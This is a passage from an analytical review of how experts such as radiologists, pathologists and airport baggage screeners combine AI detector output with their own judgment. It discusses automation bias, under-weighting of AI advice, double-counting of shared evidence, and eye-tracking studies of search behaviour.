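| Both right | 7,812 | 7,812 | 0 |
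| Only the detector right | 1,488 | 744 | 744 |
| Only the expert right | 588 | 294 | 294 |
| Both wrong | 112 | 0 | 112 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,850 | 1,150 |

The pair is right in 88.5% of cases, more often than the expert alone but less often than the detector alone. The expert rejects correct advice in 7.4% of all cases and abandons a correct judgment to follow wrong advice in 2.9%, so ignoring good advice causes about two and a half times as many errors as following bad advice. But a researcher who looks only at the 700 cases the detector got wrong will see the expert's accuracy fall from 84% to 42% with the advice, and will probably blame automation bias.

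A fall of that size isn't a sign of a bad habit. An expert who always copied the detector would score zero on those 700 cases but 93% overall. The ideal user of the dot detector would get 94.9% of all cases right, but only 37% of the cases where the detector is wrong. On a test of only detector errors, the ideal user would score lower than someone who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin.

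The pair's accuracy therefore depends on whether the expert defers to the detector in the disagreements where the detector is right, and only in those. To explain why experts choose badly, we need to know how they combine the detector's evidence with their own.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. They recruited most of the radiologists through companies that read images remotely for American hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether to treat or follow up. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the probabilities an AI had calculated from it, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital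 signs and laboratory results), or both.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when the AI gave an intermediate one.

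Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. The odds of a disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so on a logarithmic scale the evidence adds up:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

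A radiologist who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's evidence would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that their reading had not already given them. The researchers estimated b and d by comparing the same radiologist's answers for the same patient with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own reading nearly full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-use automation neglect.

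Under-use alone cannot explain why the AI made some answers worse. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If the adjustment changes their decision, the new decision is the one a perfect reasoner would have made. The AI should therefore help that radiologist less than it could, but should never make their answers worse on average.

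In the best-fitting model, the radiologists' other mistake is to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both come from the same X-ray. This can do harm by moving an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI says 30%. If nothing else were known about the patient, the AI's 30% would be evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. But the AI assessed the same shadow and gave a lower probability than the radiologist did, so its answer should probably lower the radiologist's estimate. The fitted equation instead raises the estimate to about 50%, further from the AI's.

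Something like this happened in the data when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. The radiologists' own estimates rose on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by how the double-counting mistake should affect them. The error in the table below is the gap between the radiologist's stated probability and the specialists' verdict of 0 or 1.

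| Predicted effect of showing the AI to someone who double-counts | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change with correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Could go either way | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Worse | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The average effect was close to zero because the observed gains and losses, weighted by each group's share, cancelled almost exactly. Correct reasoning would have reduced the error in all three groups.

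The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, so the data don't support the idea that fear of lawsuits makes them revise only upwards. The researchers did not preregister their method for estimating and comparing these models, which is a weakness of the study, but the finding that the AI brought no average improvement doesn't depend on the models.

### Information that the detector lacks

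The usual argument for keeping an expert is that they know things the detector doesn't. That was true in this experiment, where the AI saw only the image and giving the radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if they don't.

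Seeing an AI's prediction may make experts worse at using this context. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that showing the AI changed the average benefit of the history, but an average could hide the problem reported in *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper about an experiment with the same combinations of X-ray, AI and clinical history. Without the AI, the history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the AI's prediction appeared alongside the history, this pattern reversed, and the radiologists moved further from the benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most. Some of this is rational, since an expert with a good prediction has less need of other information, but a reversal is harder to defend on those grounds.

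Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the AI or the radiologist should decide each case, and that the radiologist should rarely see the AI's output. Even where seeing the output made radiologists more accurate, the AI alone was more accurate than the two together. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw it. The best policy they found lets the AI decide when it is confident and sends uncertain cases to a radiologist. This is similar to the decision referral that some breast screening researchers have simulated, except that under Agarwal and colleagues' policy the radiologist would usually not see the AI's score.

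How many cases should go to the radiologist depends on the cost of a mistake. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), if a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, the AI should decide nearly every case when a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. When a missed diagnosis costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and they should work without the AI in most of those. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would see the AI's output far more often.

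The proposed policy is based on how radiologists used the AI in this experiment, and they might use it differently under other conditions. They saw fifty example patients with the AI's output before they began, but the experiment did not test whether longer training or feedback would improve their reasoning. The AI's output gave them probabilities without showing what in the image had led to them, and a different display might make the overlap easier to recognise. Under the policy, radiologists would also soon learn that they were only seeing cases that were difficult for the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge could change how they read them.

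### When double-counting does more harm than good

Two theoretical papers from 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, examine when an expert who double-counts should see the detector's verdict at all. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) divide the effect of showing the verdict into a benefit and a penalty. The benefit is the value of the information the detector has and the expert lacks. The penalty is the harm the expert does by combining the detector's information badly with their own. Showing the verdict makes the expert perform worse whenever the penalty is larger than the benefit.

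Their model treats the evidence in a case as a pool of separate clues. The expert notices some clues and the detector detects some, and the overlap λ is the share of the detector's clues that the expert already has. An expert who commits correlation neglect treats the detector's output as independent evidence and so counts the shared clues twice.

If the overlap is low, the pair is best until the detector becomes so good that the expert only makes the result worse. If the overlap is moderate, a weak detector makes the expert worse and should stay hidden, a better one makes the pair the best choice, and a very good one should decide alone. If the overlap is high, the pair is never best, and whichever of the two is better should work alone.

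The overlap between the detector's clues and the expert's doesn't necessarily shrink as detectors improve. If a better detector only picks up more clues from the same pool, the share of its clues that the expert already knows stays the same on average. Amin and colleagues conclude that unless experts learn to use detectors better, the detector alone will eventually be the most accurate choice.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, add under-use to this picture. Their expert multiplies the detector's evidence by a trust factor β, which is 1 for full trust and lower for an expert who discounts it. They assume that half of all cases contain a target and that the evidence follows bell curves, so their results translate into d′. Let k be the square of the detector's d′ divided by the square of the expert's. For an expert who trusts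 the detector fully and ignores the overlap entirely, their formula for accuracy reduces to two conditions:

The pair beats the expert alone if k > 2λ − 1.

The pair beats the detector alone if 1 + k > 2λk².

If the expert already has less than half of the detector's evidence, double-counting cannot make the pair less accurate than the expert. But if their evidence overlaps at all, a good enough detector will be more accurate than the pair, because k² grows faster than k.

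Here are some results for an expert with a d′ of 2, who is right 84.1% of the time when working alone. A β of 0.3 is close to the ratio of the two weights in the radiology experiment.

| Detector's d′ | Detector alone | Overlap λ | Pair, full trust | Pair, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 0 | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.8 | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 0 | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 0.4 | 92.6% | 89.8% |

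When a weak detector mostly repeats what the expert already knows, an expert who fully trusts it does slightly worse than one working alone. Discounting the detector removes that loss, and a weight of 0.3 is close to ideal in that example. With a strong detector, the same discount lowers performance by nearly three percentage points, whether or not its evidence overlaps with the expert's. As Kong and colleagues point out, telling experts to trust the detector more can therefore help or hurt, depending on the detector.

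The harm from double-counting alone is less than one percentage point in these examples. The formula also fails to reproduce one of the results it was meant to explain. It predicts that a pair with a β of 0.3 will beat the expert whenever the detector is at least as good as the expert, unless their overlap is complete. Most of the radiologists had a detector that good, but on average they gained nothing. Real X-rays may not produce bell curves, and the conditions in them are usually much rarer than 50%. The model is useful for seeing whether each factor helps or hurts, but a hospital should not use it to decide whether to show radiologists a score.

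Kong and colleagues also fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave it only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone did better than people using it. In a simulation, correcting people's trust raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama. These results are further evidence of under-use but only weak evidence about double-counting, because the overlap in these data was too small to measure precisely how aware people were of it. The radiology experiment remains the better evidence that experts double-count.

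### What experts do when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of planted errors. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers planted 12 wrong ones among the next 40.

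According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study, 11 of the radiologists were inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and 5 very experienced, the last group averaging more than 15 years of practice. The left half of the table shows the share of mammograms each group categorized correctly. The right half is an estimate, explained below.

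| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Implied accuracy unaided | Implied share of disagreements yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% | 60% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% | 37% |

In these results, inexperienced radiologists were about 80% accurate on mammograms with right suggestions and 20% accurate on mammograms with wrong ones. People often describe this as accuracy falling from 80% to 20%, as if the radiologists would have reached 80% by themselves. The right suggestions will have raised the first number, and all the readings were aided, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done alone.

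We can roughly estimate how often each group yielded if we assume that it did so in a fixed share of disagreements, as in the example at the start of this section, and that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. If a radiologist is right alone with probability a and yields in a share y of disagreements, the radiologist is right with probability a + (1 − a)y when the suggestion is right and a(1 − y) when it is wrong. The difference between these two probabilities is y.

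On these assumptions, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time over the 40 mammograms, compared with 49% unaided. They would have reached 70% by copying every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones. So even in the standard demonstration of automation bias, the most biased group may have scored higher by relying on the system more. These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions, and a high score is not the same as good care. The very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time with the suggestions and 72% without them.

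*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* compares how pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, performed with and without help from a real model. The mammography study lacks this comparison. On difficult cases, the pathologists were right 76% of the time alone, 95% when the model was right and 31% when it was wrong. On easier cases, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. Wrong output lowered their accuracy far more on difficult cases, where they had less evidence of their own to set against it, so following the model looks more like a reasonable response to uncertainty than blind obedience.

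Bad advice can mislead experts even when they think it comes from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### False alarms and time pressure

The mammography study measured agreement on a scale, which makes it hard to judge the harm to patients. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) examined what readers would do next. Aneurysms are weak, bulging spots in arteries. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with commercial detection software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. These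 were errors the software had actually made, not ones invented for the study.

Without the software, the three least experienced readers, all radiology trainees, were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely marked spots. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. Their hit rate over the whole set also rose from 69% to 100%, but this overstates the software's benefit, because the researchers had picked the other ten scans for containing an aneurysm that it had found. The same willingness to believe the marks led the trainees both to recommend unnecessary scans and to find more aneurysms.

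Some radiologists described reasons to follow bad advice even when they don't believe it. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another said that the doctors who order scans become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. Researchers who record only final decisions would count this as automation bias, but better reasoning would not remove it.

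*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 pathology experts on estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, a task on which even specialists often disagree. Each expert estimated 20 images alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates displayed. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a particular genetic test. The study used a real AI rather than simulated advice. About half of the AI's results on these images were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

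In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, the expert changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This is the 7% rate of automation bias that the researchers report. In another 29, the expert changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct estimate. The 7% is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The comparable figure in the example at the start of this section is 2.9%. Some of the 38 answers may have changed by chance, because people often give different answers when they make such estimates twice. The study had no second round without the AI to measure this.

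The researchers conclude that the experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the AI was right or wrong. Yet in their assisted estimates, the experts on average gave the AI's number a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues treat this pull towards the AI as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. However, it is sensible to move halfway towards an equally good and independent adviser, and the experts' average error fell with the AI's help. It looks less sensible that they also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though less strongly than towards its good ones.

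Experts made half their estimates under a ten-second countdown. The countdown raised the weight they gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48, but wrong AI estimates led them to change right answers to wrong ones equally often with and without it, 19 times in 280 each. Those wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 readings in each group, that difference is suggestive at best. A countdown is also unlike the pressure of a real working day, which comes from a long list of cases.

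### How far planted errors can be trusted

Studies plant errors much more often than real detectors make them. A detector that was wrong on 12 of every 40 mammograms would not stay on the market. The higher error rate greatly changes the detector's apparent effect on joint performance. The expert who yields in half of all disagreements improves from 84% to 88.5% with a detector that is right 93% of the time. With a detector that is right 70% of the time, as in the mammography test, the same expert's accuracy drops to 77%. The expert behaves the same way in both cases, but the detector would appear to help in one study and harm in the other.

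The error rate could also change the expert's behaviour. Readers who keep noticing mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the studies may underestimate how often experts follow a rare error. But readers also know that no patient will suffer, so they may check less carefully than usual, which would have the opposite effect. Sánchez concludes that the mammography experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not measure how large the effect is in routine screening. That seems right, and it applies to the other studies too. In the aneurysm study, for example, each experience group had three people reading ten falsely marked scans.

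### Whether expertise protects

Experienced readers follow wrong advice less often. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. The three most experienced readers in the aneurysm study were as certain about the falsely marked spots with the software as without it. In the pathology study, experts with more than 15 years of practice moved less towards the AI's estimate than those with under five. Experts who had felt more confident working alone also moved less. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

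Experience protects experts only partly, though. Very experienced radiologists still miscategorized more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, and the liver cancer model misled some pathologists who specialize in that kind of diagnosis. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

A good user also has to follow good advice as well as resist bad advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 sets of bone X-rays. When the AI was right, it still improved accuracy in both groups. An experienced reader who ignored it would have avoided its mistakes but lost that benefit.

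This may be why experience seems to protect experts in studies of planted errors but not in the chest X-ray experiment, which included the AI's good advice as well as its bad. In that experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted who would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists who more accurately judged their own skill without the AI gained more from using it.

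## How a detector changes where experts look

An expert can weigh a detector's verdict against their own reading of a case only if they have made one. A detector can lead the expert to examine less of the case, which makes their own reading worse before they combine it with the verdict. In experiments on how people combine two opinions, researchers mostly assume that participants form their own opinion, because they have the case in front of them and little else to do.

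Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments with automated systems and decision aids in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Researchers had typically treated the two as separate problems.

In their theory, attention is limited, so an expert who trusts the detector and is busy with something else will shift some attention away from the raw evidence, such as the X-ray or the instrument reading. The detector is usually right, so nothing bad happens, and the expert trusts it more and checks a little less the next time. This can go on for a long time, until the detector makes a mistake that the expert would once have caught. Missing a problem because the detector didn't flag it is called an omission error, and acting on a false alarm is called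 a commission error.

A baggage screener who sees a detector's green light may never look at the corner of the bag where the knife is, or may look at the knife without noticing it because they are thinking about the queue. Psychologists call an extreme form of the second failure inattentional blindness, which means failing to see a visible object while paying attention to something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists, working without a detector, searched CT scans for small growths in the lungs. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average growth, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Experts can evidently overlook something that large in an image they are examining carefully if they aren't looking for it.

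According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, although the mammography study with planted errors suggests that long experience reduces the bias.

### Watching a machine while doing something else

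Much of the theory goes back to an experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

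The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, it stayed either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine kept changing. Other participants, who only had to monitor the systems, caught failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability.

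So the failures weren't hard to see, but people missed them when they also had an aircraft to fly. The routine's average reliability can't easily explain the difference either. The changing routine's average fell between those of the constantly poor and constantly good routines, so people who based their checking on the average should have checked it more than the good one and less than the poor one. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constancy had made people complacent.

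Competing tasks may not be the whole explanation, because radiologists and baggage screeners usually have one task at a time but still have to divide their attention within each image. A radiologist who spends five more seconds on a marked spot has to take longer over the image or spend less time on the rest of it.

### When checking less is sensible

Checking a reliable machine less can be reasonable. Suppose that a full check takes one minute and finds 80% of the targets a detector has missed. If one in 2,000 of the cases that the detector passes as clear contains a target, checking them all takes 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours, for each target found. That is probably worth it for a bomb but probably not for a scratch on a phone case. An ideal inspector would therefore not check the phone cases that the detector passes, and would sometimes let a scratched one through without being complacent.

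On this view, to demonstrate complacency, researchers have to work out how much checking would be best and then show that people do less. It isn't enough to show that people check less with a detector than without one, or that they miss some of its errors, because the ideal inspector would also do both.

The flight simulator results only partly answer this objection. They show that the participants could have caught more failures, but catching more might have meant flying worse. When monitoring was the only task, checking took no attention away from other work, so a rational person would have checked often. The difference between constant and changing routines also has a rational explanation, since it makes sense to watch a machine more closely when its reliability keeps changing.

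A better reply is that people rarely know a detector's error rate or calculate how much harm a miss would do, so they have to learn how much to check from what happens. If one in every 2,000 silent cases has a hidden target, an expert who stopped checking would have an even chance of getting through the next 1,400 or so without a miss. They would save a minute on every case, and when a miss finally came, they might never hear of it. Someone learning this way has no reason to stop cutting back at the best level of checking, because they have no sign that they have reached it.

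That is a good reason to expect complacency, but to measure it, researchers need a record of what people looked at and a task in which they can calculate how much checking is right, given the time and effort it takes. Without both, it is safer to say only that a detector has changed how people search. Whether the search has become worse depends on what they miss.

### Prompts in the wrong place

A detector that marks a place in an image helps by drawing the eye there. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, had 60 people look for knives in simulated luggage, with each bag shown for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. One aid marked the part of the bag where a knife might be, and another only recommended stopping the bag or letting it pass. When the aids were right 90% of the time, both improved discrimination, but the marked location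 helped more. When they were right 60% of the time, the benefit disappeared.

A misplaced mark, however, draws the eye away from the target. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection*, a study of cancer detection, suggests that people prioritize the marked area and search other areas less.

That can turn a wrong mark into a missed cancer, even when the expert doesn't believe the mark.

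Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional screeners at an international airport, 99 of whom they included in the analysis. The screeners had 15 seconds to search each colour X-ray of a bag for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything that might be a bomb. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs and also drew 32 wrong frames, which the experimenters placed differently for three groups:

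| Group | Wrong frames in harmless bags | Wrong frames in bags with a gun or knife elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 |
| Misplaced frames only | 0 | 32 |
| Both | 16 | 16 |

In both groups with misplaced frames, screeners missed about eight percentage points more knives than those who saw only ordinary false alarms. The increase was smaller for guns, which are easier to spot. The eight points are an average over all bags with knives, at most half of which had a misplaced frame. If the frames did no harm in the other bags, the increase in bags with a misplaced frame was about 16 points or more.

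The group with only misplaced frames did worse on knives than the group with ordinary false alarms, even though, for them, a frame around something harmless always meant that the bag contained a gun or a knife. They had 66 practice images with feedback in which to notice this.

Huegli and colleagues take their results as evidence against complacency. The screeners accepted correct frames far more often than wrong ones, and they had little reason to trust the detector blindly, since only 48 of its 80 frames were correct. They also found at least ten or so of the 16 bombs it missed. But the knives were outside the frames, and a screener who correctly decides that a framed object is not a bomb can still fail to search the rest of the bag. The detector can therefore do harm even when screeners don't trust it, because checking its frames takes time and attention.

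The researchers suggest that screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. Response times did not differ between the groups, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because screeners could have spent longer on the frame and less time elsewhere, which only eye tracking could show. The proposed remedy is to send every framed bag for a further check, while screeners still search the image for all three kinds of weapon. Showing frames only on request might also keep them from affecting the first search.

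A detector can make people search less even if it doesn't show them where to look. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) showed 45 novices an image of a whole bag for a fifth of a second and then covered it. To see more, the participants had to move a small window over the image with a mouse, so their mouse movements recorded how much they had uncovered. They had either five or ten seconds per bag. For half the experiment, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a threat, but not where.

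Participants uncovered more of the image when the bag was harmless (47%) than when it contained a target (27%). With the aid, this gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 18 because participants stopped searching harmless bags sooner. One participant with the aid never uncovered any part of a harmless bag. But the aid missed only two targets per person, which is too few to show whether the shorter searches did any harm. Accuracy fell slightly, from 88% without the aid to 86% with it, but the aid was less accurate than the unaided participants, and most of its errors were false alarms.

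The shorter time limit cut accuracy from 90% to 84% but did not make people depend more on the aid. This fits poorly with the idea that time pressure makes people rely on machines, though Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with much harsher time limits did find that effect. Their own participants also had little reason to depend on the aid, because the task was fairly easy and the aid was only moderately reliable.

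The experimenters also put 70% of the targets in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds per bag, participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the target was in that quarter. With ten seconds, location made no difference to accuracy. People in a hurry already search unevenly, based on where they expect to find something, and a prompt makes their search more uneven.

### What radiologists look at

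Eye trackers can show directly whether prompts change how people search. Huegli and colleagues cite a 2012 eye-tracking study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe as evidence that people mainly inspect the marked areas. In recent studies, prompts consistently changed where radiologists looked, but results differ on whether radiologists searched less.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without AI. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays. The researchers placed boxes themselves to imitate a detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%.

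| Effect of showing prompts | Mammograms | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the target | 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Time until the eyes reached the target | no clear change | 1.3 seconds shorter |
| Share of the breast or lungs covered | 11.1% to 9.5% | 10.5 points higher |
| Total reading time | no clear change | 4.9 seconds longer |

The mammography result fits the attentional theory's prediction. With the AI, radiologists looked longer at the cancers and covered about a seventh less of the breast. Yet their performance improved, with the AUC rising from 0.93 to 0.97. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which seems fair when the AI is usually right, though the eye movements alone would fit complacency equally well. The radiologists did not look at the cancers noticeably sooner with the AI, so the benefit may have come from examining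 suspicious places for longer.

The chest radiologists searched more widely with the boxes, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They all read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have been slower the first time because the images and task were new. The comparison also covers only lesions that a box marked correctly, so it doesn't show how the radiologists searched when the detector had missed one.

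The accuracy figures from that study do include missed lesions, and they vary widely between individuals. One radiologist, with five years' experience, found 8 of 12 lesions in the session without boxes but only 2 of the same 12 in the session with boxes, where these lesions were left unmarked. The other two radiologists did slightly better on these images in the session with boxes. The first radiologist also followed the boxes most closely, finding 99% of the correctly marked lesions, up from 82% without boxes. An average over the three radiologists would hide both this large gain and the large loss.

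### Less looking, or a different decision?

In *Automation bias in action*, published in July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied what happens when the AI misses a cancer by tracking the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers examined 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (about ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI.

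In these 14 cases, the hit rate fell by nearly half, but eye movements changed much less. The number of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, and the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Multiplying the two gives a drop of roughly 10% in fixation time per second of reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* presents the eye-tracking data as the explanation for the missed cancers. The changes seem too small to explain them, unless the lost fixations were mostly ones that would have landed on the cancer.

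Another result from the study suggests a different cause. In 14 cases the AI had wrongly marked a healthy breast, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, up from 21% without it. If they had just followed the marks, they should have done worse. On one normal mammogram, the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman without the AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Readers who became less willing to recall anyone would miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, as the radiologists in the Swedish experiment did, even if the AI didn't change where they looked.

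Eye tracking can help separate these causes if researchers record how long the expert's gaze rested on each missed target. If the gaze never came near the target, the expert probably didn't search that area. A brief look suggests the expert saw the target without recognising it, which is the closest an eye tracker comes to detecting inattention. If the gaze stayed for about a second or more, the expert probably considered the target and dismissed it.

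These categories are only rough, because people can notice things away from the centre of their gaze. The radiologists in the study by Gommers and colleagues found 82% of the cancers without AI while their fixations covered only 11% of the breast, so areas outside that 11% may still have been examined. Coverage also depends on how far around each fixation researchers assume a person can see, so figures from different studies aren't comparable. And a long look at a target doesn't show whether the expert dismissed it because of the AI's score or because it looked harmless.

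Asking experts where they looked is not a reliable way to find out. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* cites an experiment in which people examined a scene for three seconds, then tried to mark where their eyes had rested, and did no better than guessing. A radiologist who sincerely reports having searched the whole image may therefore be wrong.

The final decision sometimes provides better evidence. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a wrong prompt made participants more likely to report a cancer as a harmless lump. They had found the lump, so a failure to search cannot explain the mistake. The same laboratory saw this effect in some, but not all, of its other experiments. To distinguish a failure to search from a misjudgment with an eye tracker, researchers would need to compare the same expert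 on the same unmarked target with and without the detector. Protecting the first search might help if the expert's eyes reach the target less often with the detector, but a more thorough search would not help if they reach it just as often and the expert still dismisses it.

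## Rare targets and frequent false alarms

Whether experts overlook a target, or see it and dismiss it, also depends on how often they encounter one. In many of the experiments described so far, half of the cases contained a target, but in real screening almost none do, which changes how far a detector's verdict can be trusted. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 cases contain a target, close to the rate of cancer in European breast screening, and that a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector finds 54 of the targets and misses 6. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,940 target-free cases, producing 497 false alarms.

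About 10% of this detector's alarms are correct (54 of 551). It misses a target in only 6 of the 9,449 cases it doesn't flag. If half of the cases contained a target, 95% of its alarms would be correct, so its alarms are far more trustworthy when experts try it in a typical reader study than when they use it at work.

An expert who follows the rule for an ideal user of the dot detector should flag a case when their own evidence favours a target by a factor of more than β = (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of a target given the machine's verdict. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 100 times smaller.

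| Detector's verdict | Probability of a target, p | β if both errors are equally bad | β if a miss is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 166 | 1.7 |
| Alarm | 9.8% | 9.2 | 0.09 |
| Silence | 0.06% | 1,574 | 16 |

An alarm should make the expert demand one-eighteenth as much evidence as they would without a detector, and silence should make them demand 9.5 times as much. Those factors are the same at any prevalence. But when targets are rare, the expert's β starts so high that even after an alarm they need evidence favoring a target by about 9 to 1, if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

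An expert with a d′ of 2 whose errors are independent of the detector's would minimize total errors by using a β of 9.2, which means confirming only about 25 of the 54 true alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as confirming a false alarm, the same expert should confirm 53 of the 54, along with nearly 290 of the 497 false alarms. Whether dismissing true alarms is a mistake therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is.

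### Why people miss rare targets

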